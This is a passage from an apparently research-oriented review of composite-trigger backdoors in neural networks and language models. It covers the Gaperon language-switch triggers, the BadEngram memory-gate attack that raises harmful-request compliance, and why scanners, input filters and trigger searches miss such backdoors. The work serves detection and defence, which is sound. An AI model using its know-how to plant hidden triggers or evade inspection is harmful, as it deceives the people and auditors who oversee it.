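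They prove that the number of neurons then grows only as a power of log m. If the features are already in superposition when they reach the layer, the number grows roughly as √m. The abstract gives the larger m^(2/3), which is also the growth rate in their theorem on deep networks. The same method works for ANDs of n features if the constant is −n + 1. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved lower bounds on the resources such computations need in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*.

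The proofs assume that every feature is either on or off, that few are on at once and that the number of features, m, is very large. The proof for features that are not in superposition uses a layer whose size is proportional to (log m)⁸. For 10,000 features, that is about 52 million neurons, using the natural logarithm and ignoring the constants, while one neuron per pair would take about 50 million. So the theorem doesn't establish that the construction saves neurons at that size, although it may work with fewer than the proof requires.

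Newgas's experiments are better evidence about small networks. With three of the 100 inputs active at a time, a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons learned to compute all 4,950 ANDs approximately, and much smaller layers managed it with more noise. The learned solution differed from Hänni's. Every neuron took input from every feature, with a weight of about 0.1 in three cases out of four and about −0.25 otherwise. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to the signs of their two weights. Ignoring noise from other inputs, their outputs are:

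| Active inputs | Both weights positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative | Combined readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combined readout adds the groups with matching signs, subtracts the groups with mixed signs and multiplies the result by 4. This gives a clean AND, although none of the four groups computes one alone. Most of them respond to a single input, and these responses cancel only in the sum. If a composite backdoor worked this way, an inspector who looked at neurons one at a time would see ordinary responses to each key and no neuron that responds only when both are present. The same layer can also produce an XOR, but in Newgas's example that takes readout weights of up to 13.3 instead of 4. Training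 usually penalises large weights, which is one more reason to expect the AND.

Adding features to an AND can require a layer with more dimensions, and how many more depends on how many features there are and how many are active at once. Li and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a layer of thresholded units needs to compute all the ANDs correctly at once when k of k⁴ features are active. For large k, it needs 50k log k dimensions for pairs, compared with 18k log k for detecting single features. Their formula gives 98k log k for ANDs of three features and 242k log k for five. If the total number of features is far larger than the number active, even on a logarithmic scale, adding features to the AND barely increases the dimensions needed. A backdoor needs only one of these ANDs, which is far less demanding than computing all of them.

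These results assume that the other active features are random. If someone who knows the network can choose them, the number of dimensions needed for pairs grows with k² instead of k. A layer wide enough for ordinary inputs can therefore make mistakes on inputs designed to cause them. In a backdoored network, someone might be able to activate the AND-like gate without either key by combining unrelated features that happen to overlap with it.

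Hänni's group also proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, the AND of every pair can be approximated by some weighted sum of the neurons. An attacker might then only have to connect an existing AND to the target output. The last-layer result on CIFAR-10 suggests that a small trained network may not contain a usable one, but Yang and colleagues' text backdoor gives the idea better support. They changed only the embeddings of the trigger words in an already trained classifier, so most of the computation that kept the backdoor inactive on partial triggers must have been there already. That computation could have been any of the three described here.

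The many ready-made ANDs in a network make it harder to identify the one a backdoor uses. Hänni and colleagues warn that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, can find a combination that the network computes by accident and never uses. So a direction that is active only when both keys are present may have nothing to do with the backdoor. To show that the backdoor uses it, a researcher has to remove or alter the direction and check whether the target output disappears.

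## What has been observed inside models with multi-part triggers?

The most detailed observations come from Gaperon, a publicly released family of English-French language models. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training. According to *LLM Forensics*, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue it in German. Three 2026 studies by researchers at Inria in Paris trace what happens between the trigger and the change of language.

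Because both triggers are fixed phrases, the Gaperon models may or may not have learned an AND.

### Residual stream, patching and probes

In these models, each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. A layer consists of attention heads and an MLP, a block of ordinary neurons that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into logits for the next token.

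Activation patching tests which components matter, and it takes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on an input with the trigger and saves the activations. The second run uses a corrupted copy, in which noise replaces the trigger. The third run uses the corrupted copy again, but with one activation from the first run put back. If the triggered behaviour returns, that activation carried information that the backdoor uses. For a language switch, the measure is

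recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD triggered − LD corrupted) × 100%

Here LD is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. If LD is 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, a patch that raises it to 2.3 recovers half of the effect. The reverse swap, which puts a corrupted activation into the triggered run, shows whether the backdoor needs that activation.

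A researcher can also train a probe on a given layer to distinguish French text from English. The probe's accuracy shows how easily the language can be read from that layer, though the model may not use this information.

### A Latin phrase in a model of eight billion parameters

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues applied these tools to the French trigger in Gaperon-8B. The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and splits each of the three trigger words into three tokens. Most experiments used 100 English prompts that ended with the trigger.

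The model combines the trigger words at the last position, mostly between layers 3 and 7. Restoring the activations at all nine trigger positions recovered about 100% of the effect from layer 0 on. Restoring only the last position recovered almost nothing in the first layers, but recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5, so attention heads had to move the information there first. Many heads contribute to this transfer. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the best ten together recovered 20% to 25%.

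From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position, but language probes mostly fail to detect it. The probes detected ordinary French at every layer. On triggered text, the probability they assigned to French was near zero through most of the middle and later layers and returned to about 1 only at the end. Yet corrupting the last position at any single layer removed the language switch.

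The MLP in the last layer then turns the signal into French. Restoring this one component recovered about 63% of the effect. Restoring attention in layer 17 recovered another 22%, but its contribution varied widely between prompts and switching it off didn't reliably stop the backdoor, so its role is unclear.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that separates French from English. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that probes miss the signal. The researchers estimated the French direction from 30 pairs of sentences, and after layer 5 the pairs no longer gave a consistent direction. They acknowledge that the middle layers have no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to.

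Corrupting the last position is an imperfect test of whether the signal has moved there, because the model produces its next token from that position and damage there can disturb any output. The researchers did see nonsensical text. From layer 28 on, corrupting the other eight trigger positions, even all together, had almost no effect, which is better evidence that the signal has moved.

Noise produced repeated characters or fragments of code in 6 of 10 cases, so the researchers repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. From layer 7 on, the recovery figures for noise and ordinary words agreed to within about three percentage points. At layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% with noise and 47% with ordinary words, so the model may combine the trigger's parts at an earlier layer than the first experiment suggested.

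### Reordering the words does not remove any of them

Kulumba and colleagues also tried all six orders of the three words.

| Order of the words | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (original) | 98.9% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 96.2% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 96.4% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 96.4% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 96.6% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 69.8% |

Scrambling the nine tokens, which breaks up the words, had a much larger effect. The model preferred French on 12% of the scrambled prompts, compared with 98% of prompts with the intact trigger. The backdoor therefore depends heavily on the order of tokens and much less on the order of words. With the words fully reversed, it still fires about 70% of the time. This is less often than with other word orders, possibly because full reversal is the only order in which no pair of words keeps its original sequence.

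The researchers suggest that attention heads first assemble each word and then add the three together, since a sum is the same in any order. They say order doesn't matter "as long as all three are present", and refer to an experiment in an appendix that blocked attention to all the trigger positions at once. The experiment shows that the information has to leave those positions through attention, but it doesn't show what happens when only one of the three words is missing.

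Every reordering contains all three words, so it tests the same row of the truth table. Scrambling usually breaks all three, which tests something close to the row with none of the words. The results for the six rows with one or two words are still unknown, so this study doesn't establish an AND. If the real rule were "any two of the words", or even "the word Magnificat", reordering would still leave the backdoor working and scrambling would still mostly stop it. The proposed sum could also work without all three words. If each word supplied a third of the signal and the threshold were half the total, two words would be enough.

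The study's closest test to removing one part of the trigger is corrupting the last position in the earliest layers, which damages only the last token of the phrase. The model then stops switching languages. But the last position also has to collect the signal from the other positions, so damage there would stop the backdoor even if the last token were unnecessary.

An omission test would be easy to run. The researchers already replaced all nine tokens with common English words, and they could instead replace only the tokens of one or two words, three tokens per word. The scrambled prompts may already provide some evidence. About 4% of random orderings of the nine tokens leave at least one word intact, so a few of these prompts probably contain exactly one whole word. If the model favored French much more often on those prompts than on the other scrambled ones, a single word would account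 for much of the trigger's effect.

### Does the trigger use the model's ordinary language machinery?

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that respond to the trigger in Gaperon models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They compared the real triggers with invented Latin phrases of the same length. They also looked for the heads that track the language of ordinary text, by comparing English passages with translations. They then counted how many heads appeared in the top ten of both searches.

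The overlap, which is the number of shared heads divided by the total number of distinct heads, was between 0.18 and 0.43. Three to six of the ten heads were therefore the same, while chance would produce almost none. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the backdoor reuses existing language components. They also found that information about the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model, which agrees well with layers 3 to 7 of 32.

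To test whether the shared heads matter, Lasnier and colleagues removed them and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the text. It became worse for German, both with the trigger and with ordinary German. For French, removing the heads made no significant difference in the two larger models, which Lasnier and colleagues think is because the models were trained on so much French that it became a default. Kulumba's group reported patching results only for French, because their results for the German trigger were too noisy to interpret. The causal evidence from the two studies therefore covers mostly different triggers.

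The studies also found the important attention heads in different layers. In the 8B model, the heads that stood out in both of Lasnier's searches were in layers 27 and 30, whereas Kulumba's largest attention effect was in layer 17. Different controls and measures could explain this. One group used imitation triggers as controls and measured the first token of the continuation, while the other used noise and measured a fixed set of French and English tokens.

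If a backdoor ends in mechanisms that the model uses anyway, any step that combines the keys probably comes earlier. Neither study isolates such a step. Lasnier and colleagues compare a whole trigger with whole imitations, which shows how the model distinguishes them but not what each word contributes.

### Features that detect the trigger and features that change the output

*LLM Forensics* splits the signal into smaller pieces with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

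x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a direction, b is a constant, and hⱼ is the strength of feature j, which is zero for most features on any given input. The researchers trained such networks on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. For every promising feature, they measured how well it distinguished triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed triggers and false alarms. They also intervened on these features, either setting them to zero on triggered prompts or adding a feature's direction on prompts without the trigger.

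Features that detected the trigger well did not always control the output. At layer 15 of the 8B model, one attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly (F1 = 1.0). But adding a feature from the same dictionary produced French at most 1% of the time, and removing the features selected from that dictionary didn't reduce the triggered French at all. Features in the residual stream detected the trigger about as well and also controlled the output. In the strongest French run, removing them cut the rate of triggered French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time.

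Removing features at layer 15 reduced triggered German from 92% to zero, but in the main layer-by-layer runs, adding a single feature never produced German more than 1% of the time. *LLM Forensics* attributes the weak effect of adding features to the small amount of German in the training data. That explanation is doubtful, because the paper also reports that an autoencoder trained on text without any triggers had a feature that made the model write German 93% of the time. The features selected for detecting the trigger may therefore not have been the ones that set the language.

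Some features only reflect an output that earlier layers have already determined. After the last MLP, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on triggered prompts. Removing the selected features there did not reduce French output, which rose slightly from 71% to 77%. This feature could show an auditor that the model was producing French, but it would not help them locate the trigger.

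These results don't show that any feature computes an AND, even where F1 is perfect. Translation requests and ordinary text rarely contain any of the Latin words, so a feature that responded to "Nocturnus" alone could score as well as one that required the whole phrase. Some of the best detectors may also be looser than an AND. In 13 of the 27 layers that the researchers could compare in the 8B model, at least one feature detected both the French and the German trigger with an F1 of 0.8 or more. The two triggers share no words, so such a feature can't simply be an AND of the words in one of them. It might respond to unusual Latin phrases in general, or to a "trigger found" signal that earlier layers have already computed. The 1B model had no such shared features.

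### BadEngram and a gate that researchers can close

Some recent models have an explicit gate built in, which makes the experiment much easier. DeepSeek's Engram design adds a large memory table to a language model. The last few tokens determine which rows the model retrieves, and a gate between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the retrieved values enter the residual stream. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by changing only this memory system.

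The researchers studied the mechanism in a four-layer model with 14.2 million parameters that had to choose one of five tools. A six-token trigger made the model choose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time. On matching inputs without the trigger, it chose that tool 0.1% of the time. They then kept the trigger in the input and changed one stage at a time.

| Intervention on triggered inputs | Attack success rate |
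|---|---|
| None | 96.60% |
| Retrieve the rows for the matching input without the trigger | 0.13% |
| Replace the retrieved values with clean ones | 0.15% |
| Close the gates at the trigger | 0.32% |
| Clean gates, attacked values | 95.07% |
| Attacked gates, clean values | 8.90% |

Closing the gates stops the backdoor, so the malicious signal must pass through them. The last two rows are evidence against the gates recognising the trigger, because the backdoor works almost as well with gates computed as in the clean model, provided that the attacked values pass through them. The memory lookup selects the malicious content, and the gate mostly lets it through.

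Researchers could make the same mistake with an ordinary composite backdoor. If switching off a component stops the attack, the component might compute the AND, or it might only carry the result. Swapping its inputs separately, as Fogel and colleagues did with gates and values, can distinguish these two cases.

A table lookup is a kind of AND, because retrieving the row for three particular tokens requires all three in sequence, unless another sequence happens to share the same address. But a six-token trigger contains many shorter sequences, so part of the trigger would still retrieve some of the altered rows. The 0.1% false activation rate was measured on inputs with no trigger, so it doesn't show whether those rows would be enough to activate the backdoor.

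Fogel and colleagues also attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model of 176 billion parameters with a related memory system, by changing 0.019% of its parameters. With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of harmful requests in one benchmark and 64.0% in another, compared with 0.9% and 0% without it. The attack therefore works on a large model, but they ran the gate experiments only on the small one.

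### Earlier results from small models

A model's attention can be misleading about what triggers a backdoor. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), Shen, Ji and colleagues planted triggers in BERT that forced its internal summary of a text to a fixed list of numbers. One trigger was the nonsense word "uw", which BERT splits into the tokens "u" and "w". In layers 7 to 12, the position that holds the summary attended strongly to "u" but only weakly to "w". Yet "u" by itself never activated the backdoor, however many times the researchers inserted it.

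They propose that "w" acts earlier. In the first three layers, "u" attends to "w", which apparently changes what "u" later passes on. They call the dominant token a star and its helpers planets, and found that longer triggers can also contain tokens that make no difference. The experiment does test an incomplete trigger, but only with one half of one short word missing. If the model simply added up evidence, enough copies of "u" might have crossed the threshold, unless earlier layers limited their combined strength. Repeated copies failed, which fits better with a gate in which one token controls what the other contributes.

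Another experiment in the same paper is consistent with the effects of trigger copies adding up. Shen and colleagues varied how many copies of a trigger each poisoned training text contained, then fine-tuned the models on Amazon reviews and counted how many copies it took to change a label.

| Copies in each poisoned text | Average copies needed afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.77 |
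| 7 | 4.98 |
| 9 | 10.09 |

In the models trained on seven or nine copies of the trigger word, the backdoor activated only when several copies were present, even though the training included no negative samples with fewer copies. This is unusual, because composite backdoors trained without negative samples tend to activate on part of the trigger. However, repeating one word isn't the same as combining different keys, and the fine-tuning may have weakened each copy's effect.

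Shen and colleagues also swapped word embeddings between clean and backdoored models. The backdoored layers still produced the malicious output with clean embeddings, but the clean layers didn't produce it with backdoored embeddings. Yang and colleagues had put their backdoor entirely into the embeddings of the trigger words, so a backdoor's location depends partly on which parameters the attacker trains.

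Two years later, Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, found that MLPs were necessary for a backdoor in a toy model. The three-layer, 338,000-parameter model was trained on strings of positive and negative words (plus neutral ones in a second version). A single trigger word made it continue a positive string with negative words. When they replaced the output of any one of the three MLPs with its average, the effect disappeared completely.

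That holds for the backdoor this network learned. When Lamparth and Reuel froze the MLPs while planting the backdoor, the model still learned one, though it was 60% weaker and took 50% longer to train. The result is also not direct evidence about composite triggers, because the trigger was one word. They tested a three-word phrase in GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, but that backdoor worked only 29% of the time before any MLP was removed. Removing the MLP from any one of layers 2, 3, 4 or 6 reduced this to between 13% and 19%, and removing those in layers 2 and 3 together reduced it to 12%. The first MLP was the only one that the backdoor in this larger model could not work without, and removing it also broke the model's language.

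### Patching one key at a time

None of the experiments above pat同es one key at a time in a backdoor trained with negative samples. A good subject for that would be Huang and colleagues' model that requires "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the input, because its false trigger rates already show that it behaves like an AND.

The researcher would prepare four versions of each prompt: one with both keys, one with each key alone, and one with neither. A neutral word of the same length in tokens would replace each missing key, so that everything else stays in the same position. The first measurement is the interaction between the keys, where z is the logit of the target output:

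I = z(both) − z(first only) − z(second only) + z(neither)

If each key adds its own amount to the logit, I is zero. This distinguishes competition between labels from the other two candidate mechanisms. In the earlier airplane and automobile example, the "bird" logits give I = 5 − 2 − 2 + (−1) = 0, even though the final label follows an AND. The thresholded unit example gives I = 10, and the attention gate gives 5.92. Real networks will show some interaction between any two words, so the measurement needs a baseline from an unpoisoned model.

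Patching can then locate the step that combines the keys. The researcher removes only "frankly", restores one component at a time from the run with both keys, and notes which components bring back the target output. They then repeat the test with only "instantly" removed. A component that restores the output in just one case carries information about one key, while one that restores it in both comes at or after the point where the two signals are combined.

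Two further interventions would distinguish the thresholded unit from the attention gate. One is to double the strength of one key's feature while the other key is absent. The second, which follows the BadEngram experiment, is to keep both keys in the prompt but copy the attention paid to the second key from a run without the first.

| Measurement | Thresholded unit | Competition between labels | Attention gate |
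|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction I | positive | near zero | positive |
| One key at double strength, the other absent | fires | stays inactive | stays inactive |
| Attention to the second key copied from a run without the first | fires | fires | stays inactive |

These predictions assume that the first key controls the attention gate, so the researcher should repeat the last test with the keys swapped. A network may also mix the mechanisms, in which case the value of I would be positive but smaller than the total rise in the target's logit, and each intervention would weaken the backdoor without stopping it.

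## Why do searches for one compact trigger miss these backdoors?

Searches miss composite backdoors for three reasons. The trigger can be as large as an ordinary object, it can reuse features that the network already had, and one part of the trigger alone may change the output so little that finding it doesn't guide the search to the rest. Which reasons apply depends on the backdoor. The first, for example, applies to a trigger made of two objects in a photograph but not to one made of two words in a prompt.

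Much of the evidence on images comes from 2020, when Lin and colleagues ran two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, on their composite backdoors.

### Neural Cleanse and the smallest patch

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut. If a small sticker makes a network label every picture "speed limit", a small change is enough to move any picture into that class. Moving every picture into a class without a backdoor takes a larger change.

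The scanner measures this for each label t. It changes every picture x into

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

where Δ is a pattern of colours and m is a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. It then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

L(f(x′), t) + λ·|m|

The first term is small when the network f gives the changed pictures the label t. The second term penalizes large patterns, because |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The scanner adjusts λ during the search so that f still labels more than 99% of the changed pictures as t.

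This produces one pattern per label. The scanner then checks whether any of them is unusually small, using an anomaly index:

index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD is the median distance between the sizes and their median, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. If the median size is 64, the denominator is 13 and one label's pattern has a size of 16, that label's index is 48/13, or about 3.7. The scanner flags a label when its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median. In Wang's tests, all six backdoored networks scored above 3 and their clean versions scored below 2.

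Lin and colleagues got these results for composite backdoors, averaging ten runs of the scanner:

| Task | Clean network | Composite backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.37 | 1.26 |
| Traffic signs | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| Faces (1,283 people) | unfinished after four days | unfinished after four days |

All four indices are below 2, and on CIFAR-10 the backdoored network looks slightly less suspicious than the clean one. The face result doesn't show whether the backdoor can evade the scanner, because the scan never finished. Wang's group had scanned a different network with the same number of people, 1,283, in 5.2 hours, but its images were 55 by 47 pixels, while Lin's were 224 by 224. They also reported that scanning a network about as large as Lin's, with 2,622 people, took up to 17 days. At that rate, 1,283 people would take up to about eight days. A faster version of the scan, which drops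 unpromising labels early, cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3, but Lin and colleagues don't mention trying it.

### Why two objects are no smaller than a pair of antlers

A clean network contains patterns that push almost any picture towards a class. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reconstructed triggers from clean CIFAR-10 networks. Some looked like antlers, and pasting them onto other pictures made the network classify those pictures as deer. Neural Cleanse works only if the planted trigger is much smaller than such natural features.

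Lin's composite trigger is made of natural features. To turn a picture of a frog into a "bird" through the backdoor, the search has to add enough of an airplane and enough of an automobile to outweigh the frog. Adding part of a bird would also work. Since that takes only one object instead of two, the smallest pattern for "bird" stays about as large as it would be in a clean network.

Lin's group checked this by plotting the size of the smallest pattern as the search went on. For a network with an ordinary patch backdoor, the size quickly fell to a very small value. The sizes for the clean and composite networks stayed similar throughout, and the group saw the same in ten other models. These plots are better evidence than the size of the planted trigger, because a much smaller pattern can have the same effect as a large trigger. In two of Wang's face networks, the planted triggers covered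 about 3,500 pixels, but the scanner found patterns of size 311 and 574 that had the same effect.

Large triggers can escape detection even when they are not composite. Wang and colleagues enlarged a plain white square on traffic signs, and Neural Cleanse missed it once it was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. On faces, it detected squares covering up to 39%. Liu and colleagues found a much lower limit for one CIFAR-10 network, where Neural Cleanse caught every trigger covering up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those covering 6%, and none of the larger ones.

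Wang's paper includes a variant that might work better on composite triggers. It scans every pair of starting and target labels separately, to catch backdoors that work on only one class of picture. If the search started from airplanes, one of the two features would already be present, and the search would have to produce only the other, an automobile. The resulting pattern might still be no smaller than a natural feature. CIFAR-10 has only 90 such pairs, but Lin's face recogniser has 1.6 million, which would take about nine months to scan at Wang's 14.6 seconds per search.

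### ABS and the one suspicious neuron

ABS looks inside the network instead of measuring patches. Its name stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, and it works in four steps:

1. Run a clean picture through the network and hold every neuron in one layer at its normal value, except one.
2. Vary that neuron's activation and record how each label's score changes.
3. Repeat this with other pictures and neurons, and select the neurons that strongly raise one label, and no other label as much, on every picture.
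4. For each selected neuron, construct a small input pattern that activates it while disturbing the rest of the layer as little as possible, and paste that pattern onto other pictures.

The recovered trigger's success rate is the share of those pictures to which the network then gives the target label. In tests on 177 backdoored networks, this rate was usually 100% and never below 77%.

The second and third steps work well for a sticker, because a network that learns a sticker tends to have a neuron that responds to it and raises only the target label's logit. They work poorly for a pair of familiar objects. In the earlier illustration of competing labels, each unit of the airplane feature adds 4 to the "airplane" logit and 3 to the "bird" logit. ABS ranks neurons by the gap between the two largest logit increases, which is only 1 per unit here, and it would report "airplane" as the label,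 as expected for an ordinary airplane detector.

Liu's group says that ABS assumes one neuron is enough to raise the target label, and that attacks needing combinations of triggers are outside its scope. Yingqi Liu and Xiangyu Zhang, who helped build ABS, also worked on the composite attack. They knew the scanner's weakness, so it is unlikely that ABS failed because it was misused.

| CIFAR-10 network | Attack success rate | Recovered trigger's success rate |
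|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 0.24 |
| Composite backdoor | 80.8% | 0.22 |
| Learned the seam instead | 98.4% | 1.0 |
| Composite, last layer retrained | 22.5% | 0.36 |
| Composite, last three layers retrained | 62.8% | 0.24 |
| Composite, last five layers retrained | 77.0% | 0.28 |

The seam case is a useful control because it shows that ABS worked on this architecture and dataset when the network had learned one compact feature. Among the real composites, the network whose backdoor barely worked had the highest recovered rate, so the small differences between them probably mean nothing. Liu's group had found rates of up to 0.80 in clean CIFAR-10 networks.

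The published rate of 0.22 describes only the fourth and last step, so it doesn't rule out a neuron devoted to the combination. If there were one, stimulating it would raise the network's output for "bird" on every picture, and the first three steps should select it. But the fourth step would then have to fit an airplane and an automobile into a small pattern without disturbing the neurons that detect airplanes and automobiles, which is close to impossible.

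Lin's group pasted triggers onto pictures and measured how much the largest activation in each layer rose. A patch trigger caused a large rise, but the composite trigger caused no obvious one. This fits their explanation that the backdoor reuses existing features, though a dedicated neuron that activates at ordinary strength could produce the same result.

The tests give only limited support for the claim in the paper's abstract that neither scanner could detect any of the injected backdoors. Neural Cleanse finished on two of the seven tasks, and ABS ran on one because the available version supported only CIFAR-10. The researchers also used the standard threshold of 2 and didn't adapt either scanner to look for combinations. Their results do show that two scanners from 2019 fail on a few composite networks, for reasons that make sense.

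### Filters that check each prompt

A defender can also inspect each input as it arrives instead of examining the model. Huang and colleagues tried three such filters on their backdoored language models. None worked well, even though a composite trigger should be easier to filter out than a single word, since removing either key stops the backdoor.

ONION works like the filter that Yang and colleagues tested on film reviews. It deletes each word in turn and flags those whose removal sharply lowers the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. ONION removed 0% of the keys in the instruction and 12.10% of those in the input, so at least 87% of the prompts kept both keys.

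Huang's group attributes this to the keys barely changing the perplexity, but their own measurements make that hard to accept. With each key at the end of its part of the prompt, average perplexity rose by between 54 and 795. Putting both keys in the same part raised it by between 115 and 4,567, so splitting the trigger cut the increase by more than half in every case but did not remove it. The ONION test used different positions, with the instruction key as the second word of the instruction and the input key as the first word of the input. The keys may have looked more natural there. The paper gives no ONION result for keys at the end, where the filter might have done better.

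ONION's failure has little to do with the AND. The filter doesn't use the backdoored model's rule, so a one-word backdoor triggered by "frankly" would be just as hard to spot. The AND only makes it practical for the attacker to choose such an ordinary word.

IMBERT does use the suspect model to score each token, either by gradients (how sensitive the output is to that token) or by how much attention that token receives. It then masks or deletes the high-scoring tokens. Huang and colleagues tried the attention version on the Emotion dataset with a 10% poisoning ratio, and the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time. They suspect that attention is less informative in models trained to predict the next word than in older text classifiers. That seems plausible, and Shen's star-and-planet experiment had already shown that attention can be a poor guide to which tokens a backdoor needs.

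The gradient version might do better, because the prompts that the filter has to catch contain both keys, and removing either one changes the answer. Huang's paper reports no test of this version.

STRIP is an image filter that blends a suspicious picture with many clean ones and counts how often the model's answer stays the same. A trigger such as a sticker usually survives the blending and keeps forcing the target output, while the answer for an ordinary picture changes. Huang's group adapted this to a model that answers questions about pictures, blending each picture with 100 others and leaving the question unchanged. When they set the filter to flag 10% of clean inputs, it caught fewer than 30% of the triggered ones, compared with the 10% that random guessing would have caught.

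The researchers' explanation is that the question often determines the answer. If someone asks about the weather, the model may keep answering "sunny" whatever the researchers blend into the picture, so clean inputs look suspicious too. The composite trigger could cause a second problem. Blending may fade the red patch until the model no longer detects it. Because the backdoor needs both the patch and the word, the answer would then change and the input would pass as clean. A backdoor triggered by the patch alone could also fail to activate for this reason, so testing one would help show how much requiring the word as well matters. The study doesn't include this comparison, and it used only 100 clean and 100 triggered inputs.

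### No reward for finding half the trigger

The remaining cause of failure applies to searches of any kind. Most searches improve a guess step by step, which works only if a partly correct guess scores better than a wrong one. Negative samples remove that difference by training the model to respond to partly correct guesses as it does to wrong ones.

The three causes don't affect the image and text backdoors equally:

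| Cause | Airplane and automobile | "instantly" and "frankly" |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger is large | yes | no |
| No new feature | yes | partly: old words with a new effect |
| One key gives little reward | uncertain | likely, after training on negative samples |

The text trigger is tiny, so a defender might hope to find it by trying everything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 × 49,999 / 2 ≈ 1.25 billion unordered pairs. The times below assume that the defender can run 1,000 prompts per second and tries each combination once:

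| Keys | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2 | 1.25 billion | 14 days |
| 3 | 20.8 trillion | 660 years |

One prompt per combination is enough for a first pass, because a backdoor that works nearly every time will rarely fail to activate on the right pair. But the defender also has to test each pair both ways, swapping which word goes in the instruction and which in the input, and that doubles the number of combinations to 2.5 billion. Keys of several tokens would add far more.

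So a two-word search takes a lot of computation, but someone with a lot of hardware could finish it in a day. A defender might also be able to use fewer prompts by putting 100 candidate words in the instruction and another 100 in the input. Each prompt would then test 10,000 placements, which would reduce the total to 250,000 prompts. This works only if the backdoor still fires in such a cluttered prompt and the clutter doesn't change the answer by itself.

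A guided search can cut the number of tries from 2.5 billion to 100,000. If one key alone makes the target output slightly more likely, the defender can find that key among 50,000 tokens, keep it, and then try 50,000 tokens for the other position. One key alone would guide the search this way if the network used a competition between labels, but not if it used the multiplication x₁x₂.

Training could even teach a model to treat a lone key as evidence against the target label. A search that keeps the most promising words would then discard that key early. Huang's LLaMA-30B model may have learned this, which is one possible explanation for its low false trigger rates.

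### Trigger searches for language models in 2025 and 2026

Newer searches use this kind of guidance. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, start with single tokens and build up. They add each token to a set of clean reviews and calculate a score:

score = average of [p(correct label) − p(target label)] + λ · similarity

A low score marks a token as suspicious. The first term falls when the token moves the model towards the target label. The similarity term compares the token's activations with those of real examples from the target class, to avoid flagging words such as "magnificent" that legitimately push a review towards "positive". The search keeps the 20 lowest-scoring tokens, extends each by one more token in every possible order, and again keeps the 20 lowest-scoring results. It stops at three tokens.

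They tested this on ten copies of the language model FLAN-T5 small, five of which had a backdoor triggered by "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" ranked between second and fifth in all five backdoored models. The complete phrase ranked first in one model and second in another, and the final detection scores separated the backdoored models from the clean ones.

None of this tests a composite trigger. The poisoned reviews always contained the whole phrase, and the paper describes no negative samples with only part of it, so nothing taught the models to ignore "seriously" by itself. Li and colleagues note that finding only a portion of the trigger may be enough to detect the backdoor, but it wouldn't be enough for a strict AND. If one part of the trigger ranked no better than a random token, its chance of reaching the top 20 out of roughly 30,000 would be about one in 1,500.

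The group's next paper, *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), had more success with another poisoned FLAN-T5 model. When it ranked tokens only by their effect on the label, "seriously" came 830th, behind words such as "Effective" and "adept". It then penalised tokens that move the model's internal activations for negative reviews towards those for genuinely positive ones, and "seriously" rose to second place.

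In the published numbers, the penalty accounts for nearly all of the difference between the scores of "seriously" and "Effective". It contributed 50 × 0.100 = 5.0 to the first and 50 × 0.327 = 16.4 to the second, while the two tokens' effects on the label differed by only about 0.6. So a token with a weak effect on the output can still stand out because of what it does inside the model. A single key from a composite backdoor might stand out in the same way, but this example can't show that, because the trigger is again "Tell me seriously", planted by mislabelling reviews that contained the full phrase.

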